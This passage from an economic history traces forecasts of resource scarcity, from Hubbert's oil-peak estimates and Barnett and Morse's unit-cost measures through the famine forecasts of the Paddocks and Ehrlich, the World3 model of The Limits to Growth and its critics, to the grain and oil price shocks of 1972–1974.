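By the end of 1955 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels of oil, and output that year was 2.42 billion. If U is 150 billion barrels, the output formula gives k = 0.071, and the peak comes 8.7 years later, in 1964. If U is 200 billion, k is 0.0625 and the peak comes after 16.5 years, in 1972. Both dates are close to the ones Hubbert drew. As in the exponential index, the size of the stock enters the formula through a logarithm, so a third more oil delays the peak by only about eight years.

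US crude output peaked in November 1970, at about 10 million barrels a day. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, the year's total was 3.5 billion barrels, compared with 3 billion in the higher of Hubbert's two cases. That case gave the right date but underestimated peak output by about 15%. The forecast made him famous, and he and others later predicted when world output would peak.

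The match worsened after 1970. The logistic curve for 200 billion barrels falls to about 3 million barrels a day by 2008, but actual output that year was 5 million, so Hubbert's total was already too small before companies began producing oil from shale on a large scale. Yearly output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024, compared with 1.2 million on the curve. The country has now produced well over 200 billion barrels.

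Hubbert knew of a case like this in Illinois. Geologists there, working from surface rocks, found most of the oil they could in about five years after 1905, and output then declined for a quarter of a century. In 1937 companies started to search with seismographs, which record how sound waves travel through buried rock. By 1940 output had reached a new peak, considerably higher than the first, and Hubbert expected another cycle. He did not allow for a similar revival in the country as a whole. He counted only the oil that methods then in use could recover, about a third of what was underground, and thought better methods would mostly slow the decline after the peak.

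Unlike Hubbert, geologists at the US Geological Survey overestimated how much oil the United States would produce. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists their estimates from the 1960s. In 1962 Vincent McKelvey, later the Survey's director, called a total of 590 billion barrels conservative because it assumed that companies would recover only half the oil, when he thought 75 to 85% was probably reasonable. His reasoning implied at least 885 billion barrels. American output to date is well above Hubbert's estimates but still far below McKelvey's.

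Output can also peak for reasons other than the size of the stock. British coal output peaked in 1913 with most of the coal still underground. Smith (2010), in *On The Portents of Peak Oil*, attributes peaks to economic forces such as cost and demand, which would explain why output can later rise above a peak. Politics also played a part in the American case. Until shortly before 1970, Texas held its oil output well below what its wells could produce, so the curve that Hubbert extended partly reflected state quotas.

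### Barnett and Morse

The Paley Commission's work led to the founding of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, in 1952, with money from the Ford Foundation. In 1963 it published the first systematic test of whether raw materials had become scarcer, *Scarcity and Growth* by the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse. They took their idea of scarcity from David Ricardo, who argued in 1817 that farmers use the best land first and then have to move on to poorer land. If mining, farming and logging work in the same way, each unit of output should take more and more effort. Barnett and Morse measured the effort as

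unit cost = (αL + βK)/Q

Here L is the labour used in a sector, K is the capital, Q is the sector's output, and α and β are fixed weights that allow labour and capital to be added together.

Between the late nineteenth century and 1957, the labour and capital needed to produce a unit of American raw materials fell by rather more than half. The fall in farming was about average, while in minerals, where depletion should have been most obvious, it was more than three-quarters. Forestry was the only sector where the labour and capital needed per unit rose, by about half, mostly before the 1920s.

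Barnett and Morse gave most of the credit to technical progress. In 1961, Barnett had also pointed out a weakness in Ricardo's argument, which assumes that people know which resources are best and use those first, and that the ranking does not change. But people used copper and tin before iron and came to the light metals last, so a poor resource in one century may be a good one in the next. Barnett concluded that physical limits do not by themselves create economic scarcity, and wrote that Adam and Eve lived in a "resource-limited, but not a resource-scarce, world".

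Prices gave a less clear answer than effort. This selection from Barnett's table shows US raw-material prices relative to wholesale prices in general, with the average for 1947–49 set at 100:

| Year | All raw materials | Farm products | Minerals | Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 78 | 69 | 119 | 27 |
| 1900 | 68 | 68 | 73 | 40 |
| 1929 | 89 | 89 | 96 | 53 |
| 1945 | 105 | 110 | 89 | 75 |
| 1956 | 87 | 77 | 110 | 109 |

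Raw materials as a whole became about 12% more expensive in 86 years. Barnett counted almost twenty short-term swings at least that large in the same period, which he attributed mainly to wars, weather and business cycles. The result depends on the years chosen. Minerals became 8% cheaper if the comparison starts in 1870 and 51% more expensive if it starts in 1900. The index for all raw materials rose by half from 1905 to 1945, then lost about half of that gain over the next eleven years. Barnett therefore warned against using 1945 as an end point, since an observer at the end of the war could have mistaken the rise for steady depletion.

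Timber is the one case where price and effort both rose. In 1910 Gifford Pinchot, who had just left as head of the US Forest Service, used a static index to warn that the country had less than thirty years of timber left at the current rate of cutting. He expected a timber famine that would hurt every household. Timber's relative price quadrupled between 1870 and the mid-1950s, and output in the 1950s was no higher than at the turn of the century. Barnett thought Pinchot was right about the price but wrong about the disaster. Builders and manufacturers turned to other materials, and the economy grew several times larger while using the same amount of wood.

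### What unit cost leaves out

Unit cost has an advantage over price because cartels and taxes do not change it and it needs no deflator. But it measures past effort and leaves out user cost. If miners are working the last rich deposit of a metal with better and better machines, unit cost can fall until the deposit closes, while the price would start to rise as soon as owners saw the end coming.

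Hall and Hall (1984), in *Concepts and Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, argue that the right measure depends on the kind of scarcity. Unit cost works well when extraction becomes more expensive only because producers are working faster. When the stock is fixed, or when each ton taken makes all later tons harder to reach, they prefer price because it is the only available measure that reflects expectations about the future.

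They also relay an objection from the economist Richard Norgaard that unit cost omits many inputs. A mine that replaces fifty miners with diesel machinery uses less labour, and perhaps less labour and capital together, but it burns far more fuel, which unit cost does not count. After the First World War, labour productivity in American mining improved faster than in the rest of the economy, yet relative mineral prices were about 50 per cent higher than before the war. Barnett suggested that purchased materials and energy might explain the difference. This omission is a serious weakness for minerals, the sector with the most striking fall in unit cost, because it leaves the size of that fall in doubt. Costs probably did fall, since a large hidden rise in other costs would have pushed relative prices up more than they actually rose.

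The unit-cost measure also leaves out pollution. Barnett blamed environmental and safety rules for part of the rise in energy prices in the early 1970s, treating them as outside interference. Hall and Hall answer that clean air and water are scarce resources too, and that the rules made companies start paying for them. Later researchers extended the unit-cost series, with mixed results. *Increasing resource scarcity* reports that costs after 1957 mostly continued to fall. Hall and Hall also find that energy costs fell in the 1960s, but that the unit costs of coal and electric power had begun to rise before the oil embargo of 1973.

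### How Texas and the oil companies managed the price

Barnett listed oil quotas among the government actions that could distort his measures. In these years the quotas limited output enough to set the price of oil. In 1930 wildcatters discovered the East Texas field, whose many small owners pumped as fast as they could, and by the middle of 1931 some oil was selling for about 10 cents a barrel. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state body that originally regulated railways, responded by rationing output. Each month it estimated how much Texas oil would sell at the current price and told well owners how many days they could pump. Other oil states ran similar schemes, and from 1935 a federal law barred companies from shipping oil produced above the quota across state lines.

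By the early 1960s most large Texas wells were allowed to run for only about eight days a month. Cheap imports would have undermined these limits, so in 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower capped imports at roughly an eighth of domestic output. Between 1958 and 1966 the yearly average price of US crude stayed between $2.86 and $3.01 a barrel. As general prices rose slowly, the real price drifted down, and by 1966 it was 19% below its 1957 level.

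Outside the United States, seven large companies, five of them American, did much the same job. They owned the main Middle Eastern fields through joint ventures, which let each see what the others planned to produce and match its output to its sales. They also published a "posted" price, which they used to calculate the taxes they owed the producing countries. After they cut this price in 1959 and again in 1960, five of those countries founded OPEC. The posted price of Saudi light crude then stayed at $1.80 for the rest of the 1960s.

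Idle Texas wells also served as an emergency reserve. When Egypt closed the Suez Canal during the war of 1956, American producers shipped extra oil to Europe, and the average US price rose by only about 11% the next year.

The calm oil prices of these years are poor evidence of either scarcity or abundance underground. Without production quotas, American oil would probably have been cheaper and its price more erratic, so the steady price concealed a surplus. The quotas also distorted unit cost, because wells that stood idle for three weeks a month tied up a lot of capital per barrel. The system depended on having wells to hold back. In the spring of 1972, with demand still growing, the Railroad Commission let Texas wells run at their full permitted rate, which left no spare capacity.

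## The forecasts of famine and depletion, 1967–1972

India ran short of grain when the monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966, and came to depend on American wheat. President Lyndon Johnson delayed shipments to press the Indian government to strengthen its family planning programme, though the United States still sent India about a quarter of its 1966 wheat crop. Two best-selling books published over the next two years treated the crisis as the start of much larger famines.

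### The famine forecasts of 1967 and 1968

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They argued that poor countries had fast-growing populations and stagnant harvests, and that several would reach a food crisis by 1975. These countries would not be able to pay for the imports they needed, and only the United States would have much wheat to give away. Because there would not be enough American wheat for everyone, the Paddocks proposed triage, a practice from military medicine in which doctors short of supplies first treat the wounded whom they can save and leave the hopeless cases until last. They put India, Egypt and Haiti among the countries that nobody could save. They judged that Libya and the Gambia would manage without help, and that Pakistan and Tunisia should get the food.

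In October 1968, a reviewer in a socialist *Book Review* objected that the brothers never questioned the world's economic system. About 95% of spending on agricultural research went to developed countries, and the results did not carry over to tropical soils. Governments could redirect that money, so India's harvests did not have to stay stagnant.

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." In the first printing, he expected hundreds of millions of people to starve to death in the 1970s. In the 1971 revision, he extended the period to include the 1980s and expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to starve in each year of the 1970s. He wrote that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

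Ehrlich reasoned from birth and death rates. Medicine and insecticides had cut deaths in poor countries within a few years, while births had hardly changed. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, spraying against malaria mosquitoes began in 1946, and the death rate fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954. A birth rate of 30 and a death rate of 10 add 20 people per thousand each year, or 2%, which doubles a population in 35 years. If the world kept doubling at that pace for 900 years, there would be about 100 people on every square yard of the planet, including the sea. Like Malthus's 512 to 10, the calculation shows that growth must stop at some point, but it can't be used to predict when.

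Ehrlich based the date on recent harvests. Food output per person in poor countries had held up until about 1958, when population began to grow faster than food output or, in a phrase he borrowed, "the stork passed the plow". In 1966 the world's population grew by some 70 million while food output did not grow at all, so output per person fell by 2%. But that was the second year of India's drought, and by his own account good weather in 1967 brought food per person almost back to its 1964 level. Output again failed to grow in 1969, largely, he wrote, because rich countries had cut production after failing to sell their 1968 surpluses. Unsold grain is poor evidence of a world food shortage, though Ehrlich was right that the hungry could not afford to buy it.

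### Deaths and food supplies after 1968

For a short time the Paddocks seemed to be right. Harvests failed in several regions at once in 1972, and grain prices rose sharply. Time's *What to Do*, an article on the food crisis that followed, reported rising death rates in parts of Central America, ten African countries south of the Sahara and some rural areas of India. In 1974 floods, smuggling and bad government caused a famine in Bangladesh. The government counted 27,000 deaths, while independent estimates run as high as 1.5 million.

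Famine still killed far fewer people than Ehrlich expected. Besides the one in Bangladesh, the worst famines of the 1970s and 1980s were in Cambodia, under the Khmer Rouge and just after their fall, and in Ethiopia during its civil wars. The higher estimates for all the famines of those two decades total roughly six million deaths, while he had expected hundreds of millions.

Ehrlich's figure of ten million deaths a year is harder to judge. He noted that starving people usually die of a disease they are too weak to fight, and he cited an estimate that hunger was already killing 10 to 20 million people a year. On that broad count, ten million deaths a year in the 1970s would not have been an increase. His forecast of a rising death rate is a better test, and it was wrong. The world's death rate fell from about 13 per thousand people a year around 1970 to about 10 in the late 1980s. He had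 singled out Costa Rica, where the death rate was just under nine, and asked how its doctors would keep it down once there was too little to eat. By 1983 the rate was about four, and the population had grown by about 60% since 1966 rather than doubling as he had expected.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency that compiles food statistics, estimates how many kilocalories of food each country has available per person per day. These are its averages for four groups of countries:

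| | 1964–66 | 1974–76 | 1984–86 | 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,358 | 2,435 | 2,655 | 2,803 |
| Developing countries | 2,054 | 2,152 | 2,450 | 2,681 |
| South Asia | 2,017 | 1,986 | 2,205 | 2,403 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,058 | 2,079 | 2,057 | 2,195 |

In South Asia, the region that worried the forecasters most, food per person fell slightly in the first decade, so in 1975 the forecasts could have seemed early rather than wrong. In sub-Saharan Africa, the food supply per person was no higher in the mid-1980s than twenty years earlier. These averages also don't show how food was distributed, and hundreds of millions of people remained undernourished throughout.

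The Paddocks' list proved mostly wrong. India largely fed itself by the end of the 1970s and now exports more rice than any other country. Egypt's population has more than tripled, and it has avoided famine by importing about half its wheat, for many years with American help. Of the countries listed, only Haiti still has severe hunger. In *On the Survival of People and Nations* (1980), the philosopher Ernest Partridge remarked that the title of the Paddocks' book alone showed it was dated, although philosophers were still arguing over triage.

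### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich stood by his argument for the rest of his life. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul and Anne Ehrlich called the basic message of *The Population Bomb* even more important than it had been forty years earlier. They conceded that the book's scenarios had been far off, above all in their timing. In one, which Gizmodo has reprinted in part, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt in 1974. They pointed out that they had labelled the scenarios as stories, not predictions. That is a fair defence of the scenarios, but Ehrlich had written the book's opening paragraph on mass starvation as a plain forecast.

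He also suggested in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. The number is reasonable if it includes the deaths of people weakened by poor diet. Roughly 500 million children under five died between 1968 and 2009, and the World Health Organization links nearly half of young children's deaths to undernutrition. But hunger was already killing people on this scale in 1968, and the toll fell over the period, whereas he had forecast that it would grow.

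Another defence was that new varieties of wheat and rice had only postponed the famines. Norman Borlaug, who led the breeding of the wheat, agreed. In his 1970 Nobel lecture he called the gains a temporary reprieve and argued for population control (Kovarik 2026, *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*). Ehrlich wrote in 1971 that the new crops could at best delay the famines by "only a decade or two". Those two decades ended in 1991, and food supply per person has continued to rise.

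By 2009 Ehrlich thought the book had been "way too optimistic", Kovarik writes, because of climate change and toxic pollution. That is a different forecast, of harm from environmental damage, and it needs its own evidence. The dates in his original forecast mattered because he had based policy proposals on them. He praised the Paddocks' triage and wanted compulsory birth control if voluntary methods failed. Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026 at 93. Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) lists his other work, including a 1964 paper with Peter Raven on how plants and the insects that eat them evolve together.

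### The World3 model

The famine forecasters compared trends in population and harvests, while a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to track all the main limits to growth at once. Its sponsor, the Club of Rome, was an informal group of about seventy scientists, businessmen and officials that grew out of a meeting called by the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei in 1968. At a Club conference in the summer of 1970, the MIT engineer Jay Forrester presented a simple computer model of the world. Dennis Meadows then led an international team that developed it into the model known as World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. *The Limits to Growth*, by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, appeared in 1972.

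World3 simulates five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Feedback loops link them, so a change in one quantity can eventually affect that quantity again. Two positive loops drive growth. More people have more children, who grow up and have children too, and more factories produce more output, some of which goes into building new factories. Deaths and the wearing out of machines slow this growth.

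The other links between the sectors are mostly ways in which growth can choke itself:

- If population grows faster than food, there is less food per person, and the death rate rises.
- When food per person falls too low, the economy diverts industrial output into tractors, fertiliser and irrigation, which leaves less to invest in industry.
- Industry and farming produce pollution, which shortens lives and cuts harvests.
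- Industry uses up resources, and as the stock shrinks it takes more capital to extract the same amount.

Rising income also lowers the number of children that families want, after a delay of a generation or two.

Many of the links in the model work slowly, so growth goes past its limits before it stops. The Club of Rome book uses the insecticide DDT as an example. If the world had started to reduce its use of DDT in 1970 and ended it in 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years and returned to the 1970 level only in 1995. A population also keeps growing for decades after couples settle on two children, because so many young people have yet to become parents.

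The model is very coarse. It has no countries, and it combines all minerals and fuels into one resource and all long-lived poisons into one pollutant. The team used it only to find out whether growth would level off, oscillate or collapse. They compared this to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, but not where it will land.

### The standard run and the run with doubled resources

In the standard run, the team assumed that people and economies would go on behaving as they had since 1900. The model's stock of resources in 1970 was enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use, and was about 95% of the 1900 stock. Industry then grows until it needs enormous amounts of material. As resources become harder to obtain, more and more capital goes into mining and drilling, until new investment cannot replace the machines that wear out. Industry shrinks, and so do the farming and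 health care that depend on it. The population goes on rising for a while because of delays in the model, then falls as lack of food and health care pushes up the death rate.

The numbers behind this collapse are in the team's technical report of 1974, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*. In World3 it takes three units of capital to produce one unit of industrial output a year, and capital lasts 14 years on average. If a fraction f of the capital is busy obtaining resources, the share of industrial output that must go into replacing worn-out capital is

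share = 3 / (14 · (1 − f))

The team assumed that f depends only on how much of the original resource stock is left:

| Resources left | Capital used to obtain them (f) | Output needed to replace worn-out capital |
|---|---|---|
| 60–100% | 5% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% | 24% |
| 40% | 20% | 27% |
| 30% | 50% | 43% |
| 20% | 70% | 71% |

In the model, consumers take 43% of industrial output, which leaves 57% for industry, farms and services. When a little under a quarter of the resources remain, industry would need all of that 57% just to avoid shrinking. Depletion has no effect on growth until 40% of the stock is used, and then has a very large effect within a few decades.

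The team next doubled the resources in the model. Growth lasts somewhat longer, but industry becomes so large that it produces more pollution than air, soil and water can absorb. Pollution cuts harvests, and the death rate rises abruptly. Resources still run low, because growing use consumes the second half of the stock so quickly. For example, a stock that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts 60 years if use grows by 4% a year, and a stock twice as large lasts 76 years at the same growth rate.

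Critics complained that the team had ignored technology. In fact the Club of Rome book contains a series of runs with better technology, all starting in 1975:

| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources, with industry using a quarter as much new material per unit of output | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, after farmland runs out |
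| The same, with crop yields also doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect voluntary birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Eroded land, depletion and pollution, before 2100 |

Growth ended without a collapse only when the team also stopped the growth of population and industrial capital. In one such run, births equal deaths from 1975 and capital stops growing in 1990. Average income settles at about $1,800 in the money of the time, half the American level and three times the world average. In another run, a milder version of these policies starts in 2000 instead of 1975, and the world uses as much of its resources in those 25 years as it would have used in 125 years without the delay.

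### The table of depletion dates

The most famous page of the Club of Rome book is a table of 19 minerals and fuels, which did not come from World3. It lists reserves from the US Bureau of Mines and three estimates of how long each resource would last. The years in brackets count from 1970.

| Material | Growth in use per year | Static index | Exponential index | Exponential index, five times the reserves |
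|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 (1981) | 9 (1979) | 29 (1999) |
| Tin | 1.1% | 17 (1987) | 15 (1985) | 61 (2031) |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 (2001) | 20 (1990) | 50 (2020) |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 (2006) | 21 (1991) | 48 (2018) |
| Aluminium | 6.4% | 100 (2070) | 31 (2001) | 55 (2025) |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 (2390) | 95 (2065) | 154 (2124) |

The formula reproduces the petroleum row. With a static index of 31 years and growth of 3.9% a year,

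T = ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) / 0.039 = ln(2.209) / 0.039 = 20.3 years

With five times the reserves, the static index becomes 155 years, and

T = ln(1 + 0.039 × 155) / 0.039 = ln(7.045) / 0.039 = 50.1 years

The table gave petroleum reserves of 455 billion barrels. By 1990 the world had produced about 440 billion barrels since 1970, almost all the oil in the table, but reserves that year were about 1,000 billion. By 2020, when five times the listed reserves would have run out under the formula, production since 1970 had reached about 1,300 billion barrels and reserves were about 1,700 billion. The total is more than six times the 1970 reserves, so even the fivefold figure was too low. Demand was also much lower than the formula assumed. Growth of 3.9% a year for fifty years would have multiplied oil use by seven, but it only about doubled.

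Similarly, by 1979 mines had produced about as much gold as the whole reserve in the table, roughly 11,000 tonnes, and they have now produced more than ten times that amount. Tin mines have produced about three times the 1970 reserves, yet tin reserves are about as large today as they were then. Copper use grew much more slowly than 4.6% a year, and by 1991 mines had produced only about 60% of the reserves that the table showed running out that year. Slower demand does not explain why there has been no shortage of chromium. Output of its ore has grown about sevenfold since 1970, or nearly 4% a year, faster than the rate assumed in the table.

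The team knew the indices were crude and built a separate model for a metal like chromium, with a static index of about 400 years. The model accounted for falling ore grades, better mining methods, price and substitutes. In it, the price stays low, then climbs steeply, and users switch to other metals until mining almost stops after 125 years. Doubling the reserves delays this by only 20 years.

*The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome book, gives weak evidence of rising prices. It reports that the price of mercury had risen by 500% in twenty years and the price of lead by 300% in thirty, apparently in nominal terms. US consumer prices rose by nearly 180% between 1940 and 1970, so inflation accounts for much of the increase in the price of lead. The price of mercury fell by more than half in the next few years.

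### What the book claimed and what readers took from it

The main conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was that if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource depletion continued unchanged, the limits would be reached "within the next one hundred years", or by about 2072. The most probable result would then be a sudden, uncontrollable decline. The book printed its graphs without vertical scales, warned that the exact timing meant nothing, and stated that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". It also said that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would change their behaviour in a collapse. The Club of Rome still summarises the message as a warning that present growth probably cannot last "much beyond the year 2100, if that long".

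Many readers misremembered the book as predicting specific dates. In France people often say that the Club of Rome predicted oil would run out in 2000, a date derived from the static index of 31 years. Others treat the graph of the standard run as a timetable. In *Physical Basis of Sustainable Development*, Csernai, Papp and colleagues (2016) wrote that the model led to a collapse around 2030 and called that date unreasonable.

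The book encouraged some of this. The team called the exponential index the "probable lifetime" of a resource and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the current rate of growth, though the next lines added that real availability would depend on much more. The team also wrote that growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest" without a major change in the present system, and claimed to have chosen the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case.

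Some of its conditional forecasts had earlier dates. The team calculated that the world would face "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population kept growing at the same rate and each person still needed 0.4 hectares of farmland. In fact, population reached about 6.1 billion in 2000 instead of the 7 billion the team expected, and each person used about a quarter of a hectare. The team had allowed for higher yields, and estimated that each doubling of yields would delay the shortage by about 30 years. It also wrote that malnutrition might be causing 10 to 20 million deaths a year, a figure taken from another book by the Ehrlichs, so the period's two most famous warnings were not fully independent.

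### The critics and the replies

Members of the Club of Rome heard the main objections to *The Limits to Growth* before it came out. About forty people read a draft, and some thought it gave too little weight to new technology and undiscovered deposits. The Club's executive committee replied that both would only postpone the crisis.

In *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole, Freeman, Jahoda and Pavitt of the University of Sussex reran World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), with resources, farm yields and pollution control improving by one or two per cent every year. These improvements postponed the model's predicted collapse indefinitely. Freeman called the model "Malthus with a computer" because it let population and capital grow exponentially but not the technology that might support them.

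The disagreement turns on whether improvement happens once or keeps compounding. The MIT runs cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter in one step. If industry grows by 4% a year, it quadruples in 35 years and cancels that gain. But suppose that industry grows at a rate g while material use per unit of output falls at a rate h every year. If h is larger than g, total use falls, and all use from now on adds up to

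total use = u / (h − g)

where u is this year's use. A stock with a static index of 250 years would then never run out if use fell by at least 0.4% a year, since 1/0.004 is 250. Both calculations are correct, and only evidence can settle how fast h will be. So far h has been well above zero, but smaller than g for most materials, so the world still uses more of them nearly every year.

In the same volume, the MIT team replied to the Sussex group that to assume endless improvement without cost or delay is to assume there are no limits, and that the two sides held different views of humanity's place in nature. Improvement does have costs. In an example from the Club of Rome book, removing all the waste from a sugar factory would cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. But the rising cost of cleaning up with today's methods does not show what later methods will cost.

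The economist William Nordhaus criticized Forrester's earlier model in *Measurement without Data* (1973). He found that none of its relationships came from actual data and that reasonable changes to its assumptions about population, technology and substitutes changed its conclusions. He also objected that more food per person raised the birth rate in the model, while richer, better-fed countries actually had fewer children. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had compared raw data with a relationship meant to hold only when everything else stays the same. A separate link in Forrester's model lowered births as material living standards rose. World3 has a similar link, through the number of children families want, so the objection about births mostly doesn't apply to it. The objection about data still applies to World3's pollution sector, because the team admitted that it had only meager information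 on how pollution affects length of life and guessed a curve.

Robert Solow, another economist, objected in *Is the End of the World at Hand?* (1973) that World3 had no price system to make buyers and inventors respond to scarcity. He asked why output per ton of resources should not rise steadily, as the productivity of labour does. American iron use had grown by only about a fifth between 1950 and 1970, while the economy had roughly doubled. The MIT team answered that World3 already included the effects of prices, since capital moves into farming when food is short and into mining when ores get poorer. World3 does move capital in this way, but prices also reward people for using less, and depletion in World3 cannot speed up the search for substitutes. The chromium model included price and substitution and still ended in depletion, but only because the team assumed a fixed stock of the metal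 and growing demand.

Nordhaus returned to the question in 1992, after three of the original writers had published an update. In *Lethal Model 2* he estimated that limited resources and environmental damage would slow growth in income per person by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is noticeable but far from a collapse.

### Comparisons with data

Graham Turner, then at Australia's national science agency, compared three of the runs with data for 1970 to 2000 in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008). The standard run fitted the data better than a run with very strong technology and much better than one in which growth stops by choice. Turner used carbon dioxide in the air to stand for pollution and fossil fuels to stand for all resources, with a high and a low estimate of how much fossil fuel the Earth originally held.

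Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared the 2004 version of World3 with data up to almost 2020 on ten measures, including food, services, industrial output, human welfare and ecological footprint. This time the runs with doubled resources and with strong technology matched best. Growth stops in both within a couple of decades. Pollution then causes a collapse in the doubled-resource run, while the decline in the technology run is much milder. Herrington noted that the runs had hardly begun to diverge. The preface to Kossuth's *A növekedés határai* (2022), the Hungarian anniversary edition, makes a stronger claim, that the data for 1972 to 2020 followed the projected path with great accuracy.

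In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues had a computer adjust the model's parameters until its output matched the record as closely as possible, rather than choosing among existing runs. The recalibrated model still shows overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than in the standard run.

A close match so far is evidence that the team described growth well. In 1972 it expected population, food, industry and pollution to keep rising for several decades, and they did. But any sensible extension of the trends of 1900 to 1970 would also have matched, and the collapse comes from a different part of the model. The share of capital spent on obtaining resources stays at 5% until 40% of the stock has gone. Until then, a run with ten times the resources is almost identical to the standard run, so the size of the stock cannot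 be estimated from data for those years. Pollution works the same way. On the curve the team guessed, pollution has almost no effect on life expectancy at ten times the 1970 level but a very large effect at a hundred times.

Adjusting the parameters to fit the data does not determine the steep part of either curve, because the data cover only the gentle part. The computer keeps the shapes that the MIT team drew and finds the numbers that best fit the gentle part. Placing the turning point also requires an estimate of the original stock of resources, and Hubbert's and McKelvey's estimates for American oil differed by a factor of four or more.

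The dates at which the runs separate are a better test. In the standard run, industrial output per person peaks around 2015 and population around 2030. Turner wrote in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) that rising oil costs and the 2008 financial crisis might be the start of the decline. World industrial output has since grown faster than population. In the run with doubled resources, the peak comes about two decades later, so it is too early to reject that run based on industrial output.

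## The price shocks of 1973–1980 and the collapse of 1986

*The Limits to Growth* went on sale in March 1972. By January 1974 American wheat had roughly tripled in price and Saudi oil had almost quadrupled. Many readers concluded that the limits had arrived decades early, though the timing was largely a coincidence. Bad weather, a falling dollar, low grain stocks and a war in the Middle East all came within two years of publication, while the world's known oil reserves had been growing for decades. Depletion did matter in the United States, where ageing oilfields had left no idle wells to make up for lost imports.

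### Wheat, 1972–1974

World grain output fell by about 3% in 1972, after poor harvests in the Soviet Union, Australia and Canada. The Soviet government had met an earlier shortage partly by slaughtering livestock, but this time it bought grain abroad. In July and August its buyers signed contracts with American companies for about 434 million bushels of wheat (12 million tonnes), 255 million bushels of feed grain and 37 million bushels of soybeans, according to farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics site at the University of Illinois. *The Russian Wheat Deal Hindsight vs. Foresight* (1973) puts the wheat sales at 30% of average US wheat output. The US government lent the Soviet Union money for the purchases and subsidised the exports. In the year to August 1973 the price of American wheat almost tripled.

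A 3% fall in output had such a large effect because the stocks that usually made up for a poor harvest had gone. In the late 1960s the exporting countries found their surpluses expensive, so they ran down stocks and paid farmers to leave land idle. Between 1970/71 and 1973/74, wheat stocks fell by 93% in Australia, 64% in Canada and 59% in the United States (Peters, Langley and Westcott 2009, *Agricultural Commodity Price Spikes in the 1970s and 1990s*). In 1972 American farmers still left about 60 million acres unplanted under government programmes. Schnittker (1973), in *The 1972-73 Food Price Spiral*, partly blamed those programmes, along with growing demand for meat in rich countries. The Peruvian anchovy catch also failed in 1972, so livestock farmers who had used fishmeal turned to soybeans.

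Exporting governments then taxed or banned sales abroad to keep food cheap at home, and importing governments cut tariffs and subsidised consumers. People in those countries had little reason to eat less, so prices had to rise further everywhere else.

American farmers received an average of $1.34 a bushel for wheat in the 1971 season, $4.09 in 1974 and $2.33 in 1977. In 1971 money, the last two prices were $3.36 and $1.56. The real price rose to two and a half times its 1971 level by 1974, then lost most of that gain by 1977. Farmland had not run out, because farmers had idle land that they could plant again within a season or two. They brought it back into use, and Peters and colleagues report that the harvested area of wheat, corn and soybeans grew by more than 20% between 1974 and 1980.

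### The end of fixed exchange rates

Under the system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, other governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to sell their central banks gold at $35 an ounce. President Richard Nixon ended that promise in August 1971, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating. A dollar bought about 3.65 German marks in 1970 and about 2.40 in October 1973. A good whose price in marks stayed the same would therefore have risen by about 50% in dollars.

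Low real interest rates also pushed prices up. Hamilton (2010), in *Historical Oil Shocks*, notes that three-month US Treasury bills paid less than the rate of inflation from August 1972 to August 1974. Because the bills lost purchasing power, copper in a warehouse or oil in the ground looked like a better investment. By Hotelling's rule, a lower interest rate gives resource owners a reason to sell more slowly and charge more now.

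Between August 1971 and August 1973, US producer prices rose by 96% for foodstuffs and animal feeds, 42% for lumber, 19% for nonferrous metals and 10% for crude oil. Crude lagged partly because of Nixon's price controls. Natural supplies of such different goods are unlikely to have all run short in the same two years, so much of the increase probably came from money and demand. The price of wheat tripled, far more than the dollar's fall alone could explain.

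### The oil embargo of 1973

Demand for oil grew every year, and after Texas allowed its wells to produce at full capacity in 1972, the Persian Gulf was the only large source of extra supply. According to the magazine GEO ExPro, the world's crude reserves grew from 62 billion barrels in 1948 to 534 billion in 1972, and seven of every ten added barrels were in the Middle East.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Ten days later the Gulf producers raised the posted price of Saudi light crude from $3.01 to $5.12 a barrel. On 17 October the Arab producers announced an embargo against countries they regarded as supporters of Israel. By November they had cut their output by 4.4 million barrels a day from its September level, which Hamilton calculates was 7.5% of world output. At first, other producers made up only a small part of the loss. On 1 January 1974 the Gulf producers raised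 the posted price to $11.65.

The cuts in output mattered much more than the embargo on particular countries. Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, calls the embargo a token gesture, because companies rerouted tankers and the targeted countries avoided major disruption.

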